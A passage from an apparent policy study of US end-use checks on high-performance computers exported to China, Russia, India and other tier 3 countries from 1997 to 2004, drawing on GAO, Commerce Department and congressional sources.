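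Milhollin thought filling out a form and waiting ten days was almost no burden. He calculated that companies filed three or four notices per working day, while the Commerce Department was already handling about 40 applications. Tier 3 accounted for only 5 percent of the market for high-performance computers. Hoydysh replied that a chief executive who gave up 5 percent of revenue would not keep the job for long.

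Milhollin's figures could not include sales that companies had never proposed. Reinsch knew of at least one American company that was keeping its fastest personal computers out of tier 3 because of the law. He acknowledged that the notice procedure had worked while volumes were low, but said that hundreds of notices had been arriving each week since late August.

He was more critical of the duty to visit every machine. Each time a bank or telephone company they already trusted bought another computer, his investigators had to go back and inspect it, which left them less time for buyers they had reason to suspect.

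## The first year of mandatory checks, 1997 to 1998

From 18 November 1997 to 17 November 1998, the first year of the 1997 law, American companies exported 390 computers above 2,000 MTOPS to tier 3 countries, and US officials checked 104 of them. Tier 3 had received 279 such computers in calendar year 1997, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *Commerce Report* (1999), so the number of required visits was already growing.

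Companies shipped 288 of the 390 computers without a license and 102 with one, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Improvements Are Needed to Meet the Export Licensing Requirements* (1999). Communications companies and utilities bought 35 percent of the machines, banks and other financial firms 21 percent, and manufacturers and software developers 13 percent. Universities and research centers bought 4 percent, and buyers who planned to demonstrate or resell the machines bought 6 percent.

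The bureau's press release said that officials had found more than half of the computers in use at utilities, communications companies and financial firms. But that figure covers all 390 computers, and officials had seen only 104, so the type of user for most of them must have come from the exporters' paperwork.

### Who made the visits

The Bureau of Export Administration sent its own enforcement agents abroad, usually in pairs, for two to three weeks at a time. Commercial officers at American embassies and consulates made other visits. The traveling teams belonged to the Safeguards Verification Program, which the bureau had started in 1990 to check American goods in Central Europe, through which goods had often leaked to the Soviet Union. On the same trips, agents checked buyers whose license applications were still pending and explained US export rules to local companies.

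In fiscal year 1998 the teams went twice to Russia and once each to Israel, Egypt and India, according to GAO. No team went to China. GAO lists no trip to the United Arab Emirates either, so embassy staff probably made the 11 checks there.

Congress provided no money for the visits. When it adopted the law, it had already passed the bureau's 1998 budget, and the Commerce Department had submitted its budget request for 1999. The bureau did not ask for supplemental funding. It formed a computer team in Washington to coordinate the visits and write the annual report to Congress. The team had two members in mid-1999. For fiscal year 2000, the bureau requested five more positions and about $1 million, which would also pay for screening exporters' advance notices.

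The trips took little of the agents' time. Five trips by two agents, each lasting two to three weeks, add up to 20 to 30 weeks of one person's work. The bureau had 92 agents in the field by early 1999 (DeBusk 1999, *Update West 1999*). The estimate leaves out preparation, reports and the work of embassy staff, but even if these doubled or tripled the total, the first year's checks would have occupied only one or two people full time.

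### Results by country

| Country | Exported | Checked | Not checked | Share checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 191 | 1 | 190 | 0.5% |
| Israel | 82 | 42 | 40 | 51% |
| Russia | 33 | 21 | 12 | 64% |
| India | 29 | 20 | 9 | 69% |
| United Arab Emirates | 20 | 11 | 9 | 55% |
| 14 other countries | 35 | 9 | 26 | 26% |
| Total | 390 | 104 | 286 | 27% |

China accounts for most of the shortfall. In the other countries combined, officials checked 103 of 199 computers, or 52 percent. They did best in Russia and India, where weapons programs were a main reason for the law. A team visited Egypt but checked only two of its 11 computers, perhaps because the others arrived after the trip.

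GAO took the reasons for the 286 missing checks from the Commerce Department's report to Congress.

| Reason | Computers |
|---|---|
| China refused visits to computers shipped before June 1998 | 105 |
| The sale did not meet the terms of the June 1998 arrangement with China | 82 |
| A request was pending at an embassy or consulate | 35 |
| Officials planned a check for the coming year | 55 |
| Other | 9 |

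GAO gives the total for "other" as 7, but the figures for individual countries add up to 9. Companies had canceled two of these nine exports. Five more involved computers that were on ships controlled from countries outside tier 3, or that buyers had sent on to such countries, so the law did not require a visit. The last two were under investigation.

The inspector general's office used different categories for the 96 unchecked computers outside China. It listed checks as planned for 47 computers and pending for 28. Two computers had not reached the customer, and six were back in American ownership. For the remaining 13, officials had learned through inquiries that the original recipient had sold the computer, and they now had to arrange a check on the new owner.

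### Why every completed check was favorable

The Commerce Department told Congress that all 104 completed checks were favorable. By the bureau's definition, a check was favorable if an official saw the computer on site and found nothing inconsistent with the license or license exception. An official who found a military user operating the computer would have reported an unfavorable result. If the computer was gone, the check could remain open while the bureau looked for the new owner, so the 13 resold computers did not count as unfavorable results.

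Two computers covered by one unfinished check had gone to a military user. The exporter had sent them to a distributor, who resold them in apparent violation of US rules. The Commerce Department reported the case to Congress and opened an investigation, which was still under way when GAO finished its work in July 1999. The two were probably among the inspector general's 13. They were not in China, where GAO lists no computers under "other". It lists only one in Russia under that heading, so if both were in the same country, it was Israel, Egypt or the United Arab Emirates.

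DeBusk, who ran export enforcement, told the exporters that the 104 checks had produced one negative finding. She was probably counting the distributor's case, since the inspector general's office also mentions a single discrepancy, in a check that officials had only partly completed.

This case is better evidence for the value of visits than the 104 favorable results are. A press conference, publicity and inquiries had exposed the unlicensed sales of 1996 and 1997, but in this case a required check found the problem. The check came too late to stop the transfer, but it gave investigators a named distributor to pursue.

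Some of the 13 resold computers were probably ordinary distributor sales, since about 23 of the year's 390 machines went to buyers who had declared demonstration or resale as their purpose. Even so, an exporter's record of the first recipient did not reliably show who had the computer a few months later.

The clean result also looks unusual compared with the bureau's checks on other goods. In fiscal year 1999 officials completed 497 post-shipment verifications of all kinds, and 26 of them, about 5 percent, produced information that required further enforcement action. At that rate, 104 checks would have produced five or six such cases. The comparison is loose, because the 497 include computers and because information can require further action without the check being rated unfavorable. Officials also had more freedom to pick suspicious buyers when checking other goods, whereas the computer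 law required them to check every buyer it covered, including banks.

### The chance of finding a diverted computer

Suppose five of the 390 computers had been diverted and officials had chosen the 104 they visited at random. The chance that they would miss the first diverted computer is 286 in 390, because they left 286 unvisited. If they missed it, the chance of missing the next is 285 in 389, and so on. Multiplying the five fractions gives a chance of about 0.21 of missing all five, so the chance of visiting at least one is about 79 percent.

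If all five diverted computers were among the 191 in China, where officials made one visit, the chance of visiting a diverted one would be 5 in 191, or 2.6 percent. If all five were elsewhere, the chance that the 103 visits outside China reached at least one would be more than 97 percent.

| Number diverted | Chance of visiting at least one: 390 computers, 104 visits | Chance of visiting at least one: 191 computers in China, one visit |
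|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 46% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 79% | 2.6% |
| 10 | 96% | 5.2% |

These figures are the chances of visiting a diverted computer. An inspector might not recognize one if its authorized owner was letting a weapons laboratory use it. If inspectors recognized half of the diverted computers they visited, the chance of detecting one in the example would be about 51 percent rather than 79 percent.

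The actual visits were not random either. Teams went to a few countries, and officials had to count each computer separately even when a bank had several in one building. Diverted computers can also come in groups, as the distributor's two did. If one dealer had diverted all five computers in the example, and officials visited about a quarter of all dealers and buyers, they would have only about a one-in-four chance of visiting that dealer.

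Choosing visits deliberately could have raised the odds of finding misuse if agents had started with the buyers they suspected, but could have lowered them if the destination country influenced the choice. In December 1999 William Reinsch of the Commerce Department complained that his staff had to ask to see every computer but could not visit them all, so the destination country could choose which ones to show (Bureau of Export Administration, *Increase in Computer Exports and Verifications*, 1999). A government hiding misuse would presumably have offered visits to harmless users, such as banks, first.

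### Could officials have visited every computer?

The Commerce Department told GAO that the law had taken agents away from investigations. It also said that visiting every computer would soon be impossible because a growing number of cheap, ordinary machines would exceed 2,000 MTOPS.

When GAO asked for evidence, the department could not name any check on other goods that it had missed because of the computer visits. It also had no analysis showing how many computers would make the task impossible.

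The department's own inspector general was more sympathetic. Frazier (1999), in *Prepared Statement by Johnnie E. Frazier*, told a Senate committee that requiring advance notice was reasonable, but that requiring a visit to every computer might not be the best use of government resources. He shared Reinsch's objection to repeat visits and thought agents were spending time on slower computers instead of more worrying shipments. His office encouraged the bureau to ask Congress for a change, and the bureau agreed.

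GAO wanted proof that the department could not do what the law required, while the inspector general doubted that doing it was worth the effort. The mix of buyers supports the inspector general's view, since more than half of the computers went to industries that the bureau considered low risk. But in China, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency worried most about telecommunications companies, so whether a buyer was low risk depended partly on which agency was judging.

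The first year's figures allow a rough version of the analysis GAO wanted. Officials completed 85 checks in Russia, Israel, Egypt and India. If the traveling teams made all of them, they averaged 17 per trip. At that pace, checking all 390 computers would have taken 23 trips. That is equivalent to two or three agents traveling all year, which the bureau could have managed if every government had cooperated.

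The same pace would have been far too slow for a mass-market product. Reinsch told the House Armed Services Committee in October 1999 that manufacturers were about to sell tens of thousands of chips rated above 2,000 MTOPS. If tier 3 buyers had bought 10,000 computers with such chips, checking them would have required almost 600 trips. About 45 to 70 of the 92 agents in the field early that year would have had to travel without a break. Many of the computers would also have been laptops, which their owners could move before an inspector arrived.

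The department was right about where the law was heading, but a shortage of agents does not explain most of the first year's missing checks. Two-thirds of them were in the two categories that depended on China's terms, which more staff in Washington would not have changed. DeBusk worried that more requests might make matters worse. She described the new arrangement with China as fragile and said that neither her office nor the Chinese trade ministry had the resources for the number of visits the law would require in 1999.

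### The second year

Exports to tier 3 rose to nearly 700 computers in the second year, of which 473 went to China. Officials made more than 240 checks, including 46 in China, where they reported no problems. (The bureau's announcement gives the first year's total as 101 checks, not 104.)

Outside China, companies exported roughly 225 computers and officials made almost 200 checks. Officials also had about 90 pending or planned checks left over from the first year, so these totals don't establish that they checked nearly 90 percent of the new machines.

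The improvement in China is easier to interpret, since few of the first year's machines there were open to inspection. If five of the 473 computers were diverted and the 46 visits were random, officials would have had about a 40 percent chance of visiting at least one of the five. That is far higher than the first year's 2.6 percent, but it depends even more on the assumption that nobody influenced which computers were visited.

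The computer law now affected the bureau's other work abroad. Every trip that its safeguards teams made in fiscal year 1999 included checks on computers, and computers accounted for roughly half of all post-shipment verifications. The traveling agents made 330 of the 497 verifications that year, and embassy and other staff made the other 167. In China, officials had finished their 100th end-use check of American goods by October 2000, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *Commerce Department Completes 100th End Use Check in China* (2000). Most of those checks were on high-performance computers.

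## China's resistance to US visits and the arrangements of 1998 and 2004

From the early 1980s until June 1998, American officials asked China to let them inspect controlled goods after delivery, and China refused. The requests began when the United States and its CoCom allies promised to loosen their restrictions on technology sales to China. American delegations then started explaining to Chinese officials why the United States needed import certificates and other means of verification, according to *Export Controls in the People's Republic of China 1998* (Cupitt and Murayama, 1999).

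In 1985 China's foreign trade ministry began issuing statements that named the end user and end use of imported goods. It issued about 1,000 import certificates a year at first and about 8,000 a year by the mid-1990s. The authorities also let American embassy staff make inquiries about a buyer and sometimes visit the site before a sale, but they would not allow an inspection once the goods had arrived.

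### Why China objected

The fullest account of the Chinese position is a study by Cupitt and Murayama, who interviewed Chinese officials, managers and scholars in Beijing and Shanghai. They write that post-shipment checks offended Chinese ideas of sovereignty, shaped by a history of foreign intervention, and that the two governments distrusted each other on security. China did accept some foreign inspectors. It worked closely with the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the organization that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention had already inspected Chinese sites. China had agreed to those inspections by joining treaties that applied to every member, whereas an American check enforced American law on Chinese soil.

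Some Chinese officials also doubted US judgments about which buyers were dangerous, especially when American officials offered little evidence. China did not inspect the foreign buyers of its own sensitive goods either. One official said that China relied more on "trust" than on verification for its nuclear exports.

India was also reluctant to allow US checks, and Britain, France and Germany did not let American officials carry them out on their territory. These three allies did the checks themselves and passed on the results, but China offered no such substitute before 1998.

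Private companies sometimes reached agreements on export controls that governments could not. One Japanese company came to an understanding with its Chinese joint-venture partner by presenting the controls as company policy and leaving the Japanese government out of it. The partner apparently minded the controls less when they did not come from a foreign government.

Barbara Franklin, Secretary of Commerce under George H. W. Bush, signed the first memorandum on post-shipment verification with Chinese officials. (Cupitt and Murayama date it to 1991, but Franklin took office in 1992.) Talks on how to conduct the visits then deadlocked, and neither government ever put the memorandum into effect.

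### Leverage the United States did not use

According to the US House select committee chaired by Christopher Cox, often called the Cox Committee, American machines dominated the Chinese market and China had no real industry of its own for fast computers. In 1997 China unveiled the Galaxy III, rated at 10,000 MTOPS, but it used Western processors, and China could not mass-produce such machines at a reasonable cost. Because China needed American computers, the United States could have made sales conditional on visits. The committee noted that China suffered little for refusing them, because American exports continued and even increased.

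The committee counted 23 computers between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS that companies sold to China without a license in 1996, 123 in 1997, and 434, worth $97 million, in the first three quarters of 1998. It concluded that China might have received 603 American high-performance computers since 1996, including licensed ones.

That total is probably about twice the real one, because the 434 were notices of intended sales. The Wisconsin Project (2017) used data from GAO and the Commerce Department to count 286 computers that China imported between January 1996 and November 1998. Subtracting the sales of 1996 and 1997 leaves about 140 for 1998, or roughly a third of the notices. That fits the estimate by William Reinsch, the Under Secretary of Commerce, that a quarter to a third of notices ended in an export. Sales still grew in 1998, and they rose much faster in 1999.

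Washington had already withheld computers to press China on missile exports, with partial success. In May 1991 President Bush decided to deny licenses for high-performance computers and satellite launches because American intelligence believed China was preparing to send M-11 missiles to Pakistan. In February 1992 China promised in writing to follow the international guidelines on missile exports, and the administration lifted its sanctions. By October American officials were again accusing China of missile transfers, and the administration postponed a decision on selling it Cray supercomputers.

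By the time Congress required visits, most civilian buyers no longer needed a license, so the US government had fewer licenses to withhold. It could still have objected to every sale to China under the notice procedure of the 1997 law until the visits began, but the agencies cleared most of the notices they received.

The Commerce Department saw little point in withholding the machines. Reinsch told senators that well-funded weapons organizations could secretly obtain computers rated well below 10,000 MTOPS whatever the United States did (*Testimony of William A. Reinsch*, 1998).

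He gave good reason to think an embargo might not have kept computers out of weapons laboratories, but his argument is less convincing as a reason not to bargain. Most of the known buyers were banks, telephone companies and other organizations that bought openly, and they would have found it hard to replace hundreds of American machines on the black market. Pressure from them might have persuaded the Chinese government to change its position.

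The immediate cost to American companies would have been modest. The 191 computers that China bought in the law's first year were worth roughly $43 million at the average price in the 1998 notices, about $223,000. Reinsch said the 1995 computer policy affected more than $10 billion in exports. But the companies were also thinking of future sales in China, which bought about 4.5 million personal computers and workstations in 1998, and a dispute over visits could have affected those sales.

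### The arrangement of June 1998

Presidents Clinton and Jiang announced an arrangement for end-use checks at a joint press conference on 27 June 1998, during Clinton's state visit to China. Diamond's *Sino-U.S. Summit Yields Modest Advances in Arms Control Agenda* describes it as one of several modest agreements on arms control and nonproliferation. The arrangement was a memorandum of understanding between the Commerce Department and MOFTEC, the Chinese trade ministry.

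The Select Committee reviewed the terms, which were never made public, and found them "wholly inadequate". The administration told the committee that China would object to publication and did not allow it to describe the agreement further. The committee did publish five conditions that, in its view, made the arrangement useless. Other accounts support some of these conditions better than others.

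| Condition, according to the Select Committee | Evidence from others |
|---|---|
| American requests for a check are not binding. | GAO reported in 1999 that the memorandum was not legally binding. Cupitt and Murayama write that an American request counted as a "suggestion". |
| A Chinese ministry conducts the check. | Cupitt and Murayama agree, as did a senior Commerce official, Iain Baird. Later Commerce statements describe visits by the department's own representative. |
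| US embassy and consulate commercial staff attend only if China invites them. | Cupitt and Murayama agree that MOFTEC issued invitations. Baird said that the American commercial attaché was present at the checks. |
| China decides when a check takes place, and whether it takes place at all. | Commerce officials later told GAO that China limited the number of checks each year. |
| China allows no check once the computer has been in the country for six months. | GAO repeated this in 2000, in almost the same words as the committee. |

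GAO is well placed to settle the disagreement, because its staff reviewed the memorandum and discussed it with Commerce Department lawyers, but its own statements do not quite agree. In September 1999 GAO wrote that China now allowed the United States to conduct checks under certain conditions. In May 2000 Harold Johnson of GAO described to the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs the same five conditions that the Select Committee had listed, including that a Chinese ministry would conduct every check.

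Johnson probably took his list from the committee's, which it closely resembles, so it is weak as independent confirmation. It is still some evidence, since GAO would presumably have noticed if the list contradicted a document its staff had read. Parts of the committee's version also sound more like Chinese interpretations than clauses of an agreement. In it, China "takes the view" that American staff need an invitation and "argues" that it controls the schedule. The memorandum may have left such points open.

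The dispute over who conducted the checks may be mostly about wording. In October 2000 the U.S. Commerce Department said that a representative of its export bureau visited the buyer during an end-use check. In the same announcement Amanda DeBusk, who ran export enforcement, credited the cooperation between MOFTEC and the department's representative in the Beijing embassy. If MOFTEC staff arranged and led a visit and an American official went with them, each side could say it had carried out the check.

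An American who got into the computer room could read the serial number no matter who was in charge of the visit. But he depended on MOFTEC, the Chinese trade ministry, to get there, and it had given the US embassy false information in the Changsha case.

The condition that MOFTEC conduct the checks was similar to what Washington accepted from Britain, France and Germany. The scheduling conditions were more damaging, because a government that can choose the date of a visit or refuse it can keep inspectors away from the buyers they most want to see. The six-month limit, if China enforced it, would have permanently barred inspectors from a computer delivered in January and still waiting for a visit in August.

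### The computers outside the arrangement

The arrangement did not cover 187 of the 191 high-performance computers that American companies shipped to China in the first year of the 1997 law.

The first group consisted of 105 computers that companies had shipped before the arrangement took effect. China agreed to checks only for goods exported from 26 June 1998. Citing sovereignty, it refused to reopen earlier sales. In May 2000 GAO reported that the Commerce Department had still not visited any computer exported to China before the arrangement.

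The second group consisted of 82 computers exported after 26 June. Companies had sold them under the license exception for civilian buyers, without an end-user certificate from the Chinese government. China accepted a visit request only if it had issued a certificate for the computer.

The 1998 arrangement provided for checks on sales with MOFTEC certificates, but the 1997 law also required checks on the many sales without them. For example, if a bank in Shanghai bought a 4,000-MTOPS computer in September 1998, the American exporter had to notify the Commerce Department and could ship the computer if no agency objected within ten days. American rules did not require the exporter to involve MOFTEC. If the Commerce Department later wanted to see the computer, MOFTEC would have issued no certificate naming the bank or its purpose, so the sale would not conform to the arrangement.

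If the Wisconsin Project's count of 286 is right, companies had also shipped about 95 computers to China between January 1996 and the start of the law's first year, and the arrangement did not cover those either. So only about four of the high-performance computers China had imported under the 1996 rules by November 1998 were open to American visits.

Shipments to China rose while this was being resolved, from about 14 computers a month between November 1997 and the summit to about 18 a month in the five months after it.

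The Commerce Department told GAO that asking to visit the 187 computers would be "futile" and a poor use of its limited staff. It also said the government was about to raise the licensing thresholds, so many of the machines would soon be of a kind that needed no license. GAO accepted that the thresholds would rise, but correctly replied that the law still required the checks. China would probably have refused the visits, as the department expected, but a formal request for each computer would have put the refusals on record and required little more than a letter.

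### End-user certificates and the hundredth check

On 14 January 1999 the Bureau of Export Administration published a rule to deal with sales like those in the second group. The rule required exporters to obtain a Chinese end-user certificate for every computer above 2,000 MTOPS bound for China, whether or not the sale needed a license, and to report the information to the bureau. Reinsch had told the Select Committee that China was willing to issue the certificates.

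The rule applied only to computers shipped after 11 February 1999, so it did not allow inspection of the 82 earlier ones. Any computer shipped without a certificate between the end of the law's first year and that date presumably could not be inspected either.

For later sales, the certificate gave both governments the same record of the buyer and intended use, which inspectors could compare with what they found. Beijing could also stop a purchase by withholding the certificate, since exporters could not ship without it. But a certificate only made a computer eligible for a visit request, which China could still decline or postpone.

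The ministry's capacity also limited the checks. The office responsible reportedly had five staff. In the law's second year, officials checked slightly fewer than one computer a week in China. Cupitt and Murayama had predicted that requests would strain the ministry's resources and that checks would remain difficult, even though the two governments seemed to agree on principles and procedures.

One of the earliest checks reportedly involved a computer company that had allegedly given the American authorities letters of compliance that Chinese authorities had never signed. The company's Chinese representatives were also said to have sold its products inside China without much concern for who would use them. If the story is accurate, it shows why a certificate from the ministry was a stronger assurance than a letter from an exporter or dealer.

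In October 2000, the U.S. Commerce Department announced its hundredth check in China. Commerce Secretary Norman Mineta called it a sign of cooperation between the two countries. DeBusk was more guarded, saying that an agreement had taken more than 15 years and several administrations to reach and that its implementation still needed improvement.

The announcement disproves the Select Committee's claim that the conditions made the arrangement useless, at least as a way to get Americans on site. The claim was reasonable in late 1998, when one check had been completed, but two years later officials were making several visits a month.

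Officials still checked only a small share of the computers. Companies shipped 664 to China in the first two years of the law. Even if all hundred checks had been on different computers from those years, officials would have seen about 15 percent of them. The true share was lower, because some checks were on other goods and some were probably on computers shipped in the third year.

### The limits GAO found in 2003

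GAO staff went to Beijing three years after the hundredth check to ask how the system worked. GAO reported in January 2004 that China still required the Commerce Department to follow set protocols for arranging and conducting each visit. Commerce officials said China also limited the number of checks each year, but the public version of the report does not give the limit.

Other governments gave freer access. In May 2003 even India, which had earlier kept the American agents out of some facilities, let them into every one they asked to see.

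The limits affected where the department sent its agents. Between fiscal years 2000 and 2002 it approved 2,644 dual-use licenses for China, more than for any other country that GAO classed as a concern. Yet in December 2003 it listed Hong Kong, Russia, India, Israel and the United Arab Emirates as its priorities for inspection trips. Its agents had made about 40 checks on each of three recent trips, two to India and one to Hong Kong, whereas officials had needed a year to check 46 computers in China.

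The visits China agreed to could be thorough. In February 2003, American engineers examined a set of semiconductor manufacturing tools at a Chinese company and concluded that the company was complying with its license.

The two governments were already negotiating. The Commerce Department told GAO that it wanted more checks. In September 2003, an official of China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM), which had taken over MOFTEC's role, said that a new arrangement would open a wider range of goods to inspection.

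### The understanding of April 2004

The negotiators finished in time for a meeting of the Joint Commission on Commerce and Trade, a forum for trade disputes that the two countries had set up in 1983. President Bush and Premier Wen Jiabao had agreed in December 2003 to raise the commission's status. Vice Premier Wu Yi and two American cabinet members chaired the session in Washington on 21 April 2004. The understanding on end-use visits was one of eight documents listed for signature there. Others covered food safety, shipping and trade fairs.

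*The U.S.-China JCCT*, the American summary of the meeting, describes the terms only in outline. The understanding set out procedures for end-use visits and created a mechanism for consulting on other problems that arose. The summary does not mention a yearly limit on visits, a deadline for them after delivery, or who would lead them, so it does not show which of the 1998 conditions survived.

In May, Kenneth Juster, Reinsch's successor at the Commerce Department, said that the agreement allowed more than 20 high-priority inspections and that some had begun, according to Odessey (2004) in *Export Controls Aimed at China Facing Administration Opposition*. The figure may have been a yearly quota or a backlog of visits that China had not yet permitted. Odessey also reports that Juster had signed the agreement in Beijing a few days earlier, but the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Asian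 Export Control Observer* (2004) agrees with the American summary that the two departments concluded it in Washington in April. Juster may have signed a further document in Beijing to put the agreement into practice.

The United States mainly gained a schedule for visits, while China mainly gained access to American technology, because a successful visit would make a Chinese company eligible for more licensed exports. Juster said openly in October that his bureau could be more flexible about licenses if governments gave American officials the access they needed, but not if they denied it or made it too difficult. In the 1990s Chinese buyers had received hundreds of fast computers without any such condition.

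By late 2003, the Commerce Department could also put pressure on individual foreign companies by placing those that did not allow a check on its public Unverified List. American exporters had to treat sales to listed companies with extra caution, so refusing a visit could make it harder for a company to buy from the United States.

In October 2004 Juster told reporters that American teams were visiting sites on the agreed schedule without "any resistance" and had found no diversions, according to *China Cooperating on Verifying Technology Exports, Official Says* (2004). The cooperation was a real change from the previous two decades, but the absence of diversions is weaker evidence of success. Suppose the teams had by then visited 20 randomly chosen sites and could always recognize a diversion. Even if 14 percent of all shipments had been diverted, there would have been about a 5 percent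 chance of finding none. In fact, the sites were not chosen at random. American officials had given them priority, which may have made a discovery more likely, but the Chinese government knew the schedule in advance.

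## What an on-site visit could establish about a computer's use

When American officials rated a visit favorable, they normally had good evidence that the computer was in the buyer's building. They had weaker evidence of who was using it, and very little evidence of what it had calculated. A visit was therefore more likely to reveal that a buyer had resold a computer than that the buyer had kept and misused it.

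According to a 1999 GAO summary, the Commerce Department's guidelines for visits covered the computer's serial number and any upgrades, its address, its stated purpose, remote access, physical security, and signs of military or weapons work. Suppose an American company has sold a 4,000-MTOPS computer to a university in Moscow for climate research, and two agents arrive to check on it.

### Is the computer there?

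William Reinsch of the Commerce Department told the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs in September 1998 that his staff usually requested a visit four to eight months after learning that a computer had arrived. The computer might not have been installed before then. He also said that machines of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were small and easy to transport. A dishonest university could lend its computer to a weapons laboratory for several months and get it back before the visit, especially if it knew the date.

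The agents compare the computer's serial number with the one the exporter reported after shipment. A match shows that this is probably the exported computer and not another of the same model. The owner could defeat the check by moving the number plate to a similar machine. Agents who knew the model well could also look for numbers on the internal parts, which would be harder to fake.

A mismatched serial number does not prove that a computer was diverted, since the mismatch may be a clerical error. Commerce officials gave it as an example of an inconclusive visit, not an unfavorable one, according to GAO's 2004 study of export checks.

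If the university has passed the computer on, the guidelines tell the agents to record its new address, telephone and fax numbers, and the name of a contact. But a dishonest owner can name a friendly company in a distant city, which agents on a trip of two or three weeks may not have time to visit. Honest moves cause the same problem. In India, agents found that a company had sent a computer to its office in another city, so they could not inspect the whole shipment.

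### Is it still the same computer?

The serial number stays the same when an owner adds processors. Reinsch told the senators that some computers accepted new processor boards while running, and that their software adjusted automatically. A buyer could start with a machine below 1,000 MTOPS, which needed no license, and expand it to 5,000 or 6,000.

To find an upgrade, the agents can count the boards, have the operating system list the processors, or time a test program. But the owner can remove the extra boards before the visit and put them back afterwards, or refuse a test. GAO reported in 1998 that India did not let US Energy Department officials measure the performance of its own computer, the Param.

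Harold Johnson of GAO told the Senate hearing that a visitor with enough expertise could detect an upgrade. He thought the special teams from Washington probably had that expertise, but the embassy staff who made most of the visits might not. GAO had asked the agencies for evidence that countries of concern had illegally upgraded American computers, and they provided none. The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring if most visitors could not have recognized an upgrade.

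### Who can use it?

The agents ask whether anyone has remote access to the computer and, if so, for what purpose. If the university answers honestly, they can look up every outside institute it names, but they mostly have to take its word. A network connection shows that outsiders could use the machine but doesn't identify them, and the university can unplug it for the day of the visit. Outside users may also be legitimate. The computer that Silicon Graphics sold to the Chinese Academy of Sciences served institutes all over China, and a list of them would not have shown what each one was calculating.

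Under the guidelines, agents also had to judge whether the computer was in a secure area, and whether the security suited its work or seemed too strict for a commercial site. Lax security could let strangers get to the machine. Heavy security may mean that the owner has military secrets, but banks guard their computers too, and some American safeguard plans required guards around the clock. A weapons laboratory could also reduce the number of guards before a visit it expected.

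The agents also looked for signs that the military owned or ran the site, or that the organization helped to design, make, store, use or test nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. This was probably the most valuable part of a visit, because an institute could hide a program more easily than it could hide its staff, buildings and other projects. But an institute with both civilian and military departments could receive the agents in a civilian one, and weapons physicists could use a university's computer at night, when agents did not visit.

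### What has it computed?

The agents can judge whether the use matches the stated purpose by looking at the forecasts on the screen and talking to the scientists who made them. These checks provide good evidence that the university does climate research on the computer, but not that it does nothing else with it.

In September 1998 GAO concluded that Commerce's traditional visits did not verify a computer's end use. Other government officials agreed that the visits established only the computer's physical presence, though GAO noted that this at least showed nobody had taken it away. Officials at the Energy Department's laboratories, which ran weapons calculations on such machines themselves, said it was easy to conceal how a computer was being used. They believed that the visitors could not tell, partly because the visitors had received no computer-specific training.

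Reinsch answered at the Senate hearing the same day. He conceded that visits most obviously showed whether the computer was still there, and that someone without special training might not learn much more about its exact use. But about 55 of his staff were to receive such training the next day, and he said they already learned a great deal else from encounters during visits, though he did not want to go into detail in public.

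His claim is plausible for questions of ownership and access, where an evasive answer can be a clue. He gave no example of a visit that had revealed what a computer was calculating. His staff had by then made about 66 visits in tier 3 countries. All but one were favorable, and he said difficulty in getting access was part of the problem with the other visit.

The value of a favorable visit depends on how often visits detect misuse. Suppose that 10 of 100 owners are misusing their computers, and that the other 90 always pass. If nine of the 10 misusers also pass, nine of the 99 passing owners are misusers, so a favorable visit lowers the chance of misuse only from 10 percent to about 9 percent. If better inspections let only two misusers pass, the chance falls to about 2 percent. The weapons laboratories' view suggests that ordinary visits were closer to the first case when the misuse was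 hidden calculations. They were probably closer to the second when the buyer had sold the computer.

### What could have shown more

GAO thought that experts could verify a computer's use by reviewing the data on it. The safeguard plans for some licensed computers already provided for several kinds of closer inspection. Each could have revealed something that an ordinary visit would miss, but a determined owner could have evaded them all.

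| Method | What it could reveal | How an owner could get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the usage logs | Unfamiliar users or unexplained work at night | Alter the logs, or run the work under an approved user's name |
| Examining stored programs and data | A weapons program or the measurements it needs | Delete or move the files before the visit |
| Examining outputs | Results that do not fit the declared work | Keep only the harmless results |
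| Visiting at short notice | What people do with the computer on an ordinary day | Delay the inspectors or refuse them entry |
| Monitoring the computer remotely | Use between visits | Disconnect the computer or interfere with the monitoring software |

The methods are stronger in combination. An owner with a day's warning might delete a program but forget the log entries it left. Altering the logs was possible but took skill. According to the Select Committee of the United States House of Representatives, David Nokes, the network administrator at Los Alamos, a US weapons laboratory, said that every operating system had weaknesses that a knowledgeable user with a valid account could exploit.

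Even an inspector who found the right program might not recognize it. Reinsch mentioned calculations of where particles go after an explosion or the release of a chemical weapon. Air pollution researchers do similar calculations, and the Russian laboratory Chelyabinsk-70 had declared "modeling pollution" as one of the purposes of its American computers. To tell the difference, the inspector would have to know what substance, quantity and conditions the user had entered.

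GAO described this kind of analysis as costly and intrusive but did not estimate the cost. Ordinary visits were cheap, and Reinsch said sending one person abroad for six weeks to check 20 computers cost $30,000 to $40,000, or $1,500 to $2,000 per computer. A closer inspection would also have needed specialists who could read unfamiliar programs, and the people best able to recognize a nuclear weapons calculation mostly worked in weapons laboratories.

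Many innocent owners would also have objected. Banks and telephone companies bought a large share of the computers, and an inspector who examined their stored data could have seen their customers' accounts and calls. China had a further reason to refuse remote monitoring, since a permanent electronic link to the US government would have looked like a security risk. The Select Committee wrote that China wanted American computers but did not want to expose itself to viruses and attacks on its information.

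Most buyers had never agreed to closer inspection anyway, because they had bought their computers without a license and therefore without a safeguard plan.

The Commerce Department made little use of the powers it had. Its officials told GAO in 1998 that they might have reviewed computer logs in the past but no longer did. They had made no short-notice visits and did no remote monitoring. They said the exporter was ultimately responsible for monitoring the safeguards.

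GAO's own staff had trouble seeing computers even by appointment. They asked to visit three sites in Beijing, and the Chinese government refused one. Russia wanted more notice than their schedule allowed, though it did not refuse their request.

Exporters sometimes knew more than the government. Reinsch said that when his staff had doubts about a buyer, they often learned that the manufacturer had made a repair or warranty visit in the previous two or three weeks. An engineer who opens the cabinet will notice extra processors that an embassy official might miss. After such a visit, the company could offer some reassurance about the computer's location and use, but the law did not let Reinsch accept its word in place of a government visit.

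### How officials conducted the visits

In January 2004 GAO published a more detailed study of the visits, covering all dual-use goods, not only computers. GAO's staff read the reports on 428 visits officials completed in fiscal years 2000 to 2002 in eight countries, including China, India, Israel and Russia. They sent questionnaires to the 35 agents who had recently made such visits and were still available, and 26 replied. They also spoke to 25 companies in China, Hong Kong, India and Russia, and watched a team at work in Russia.

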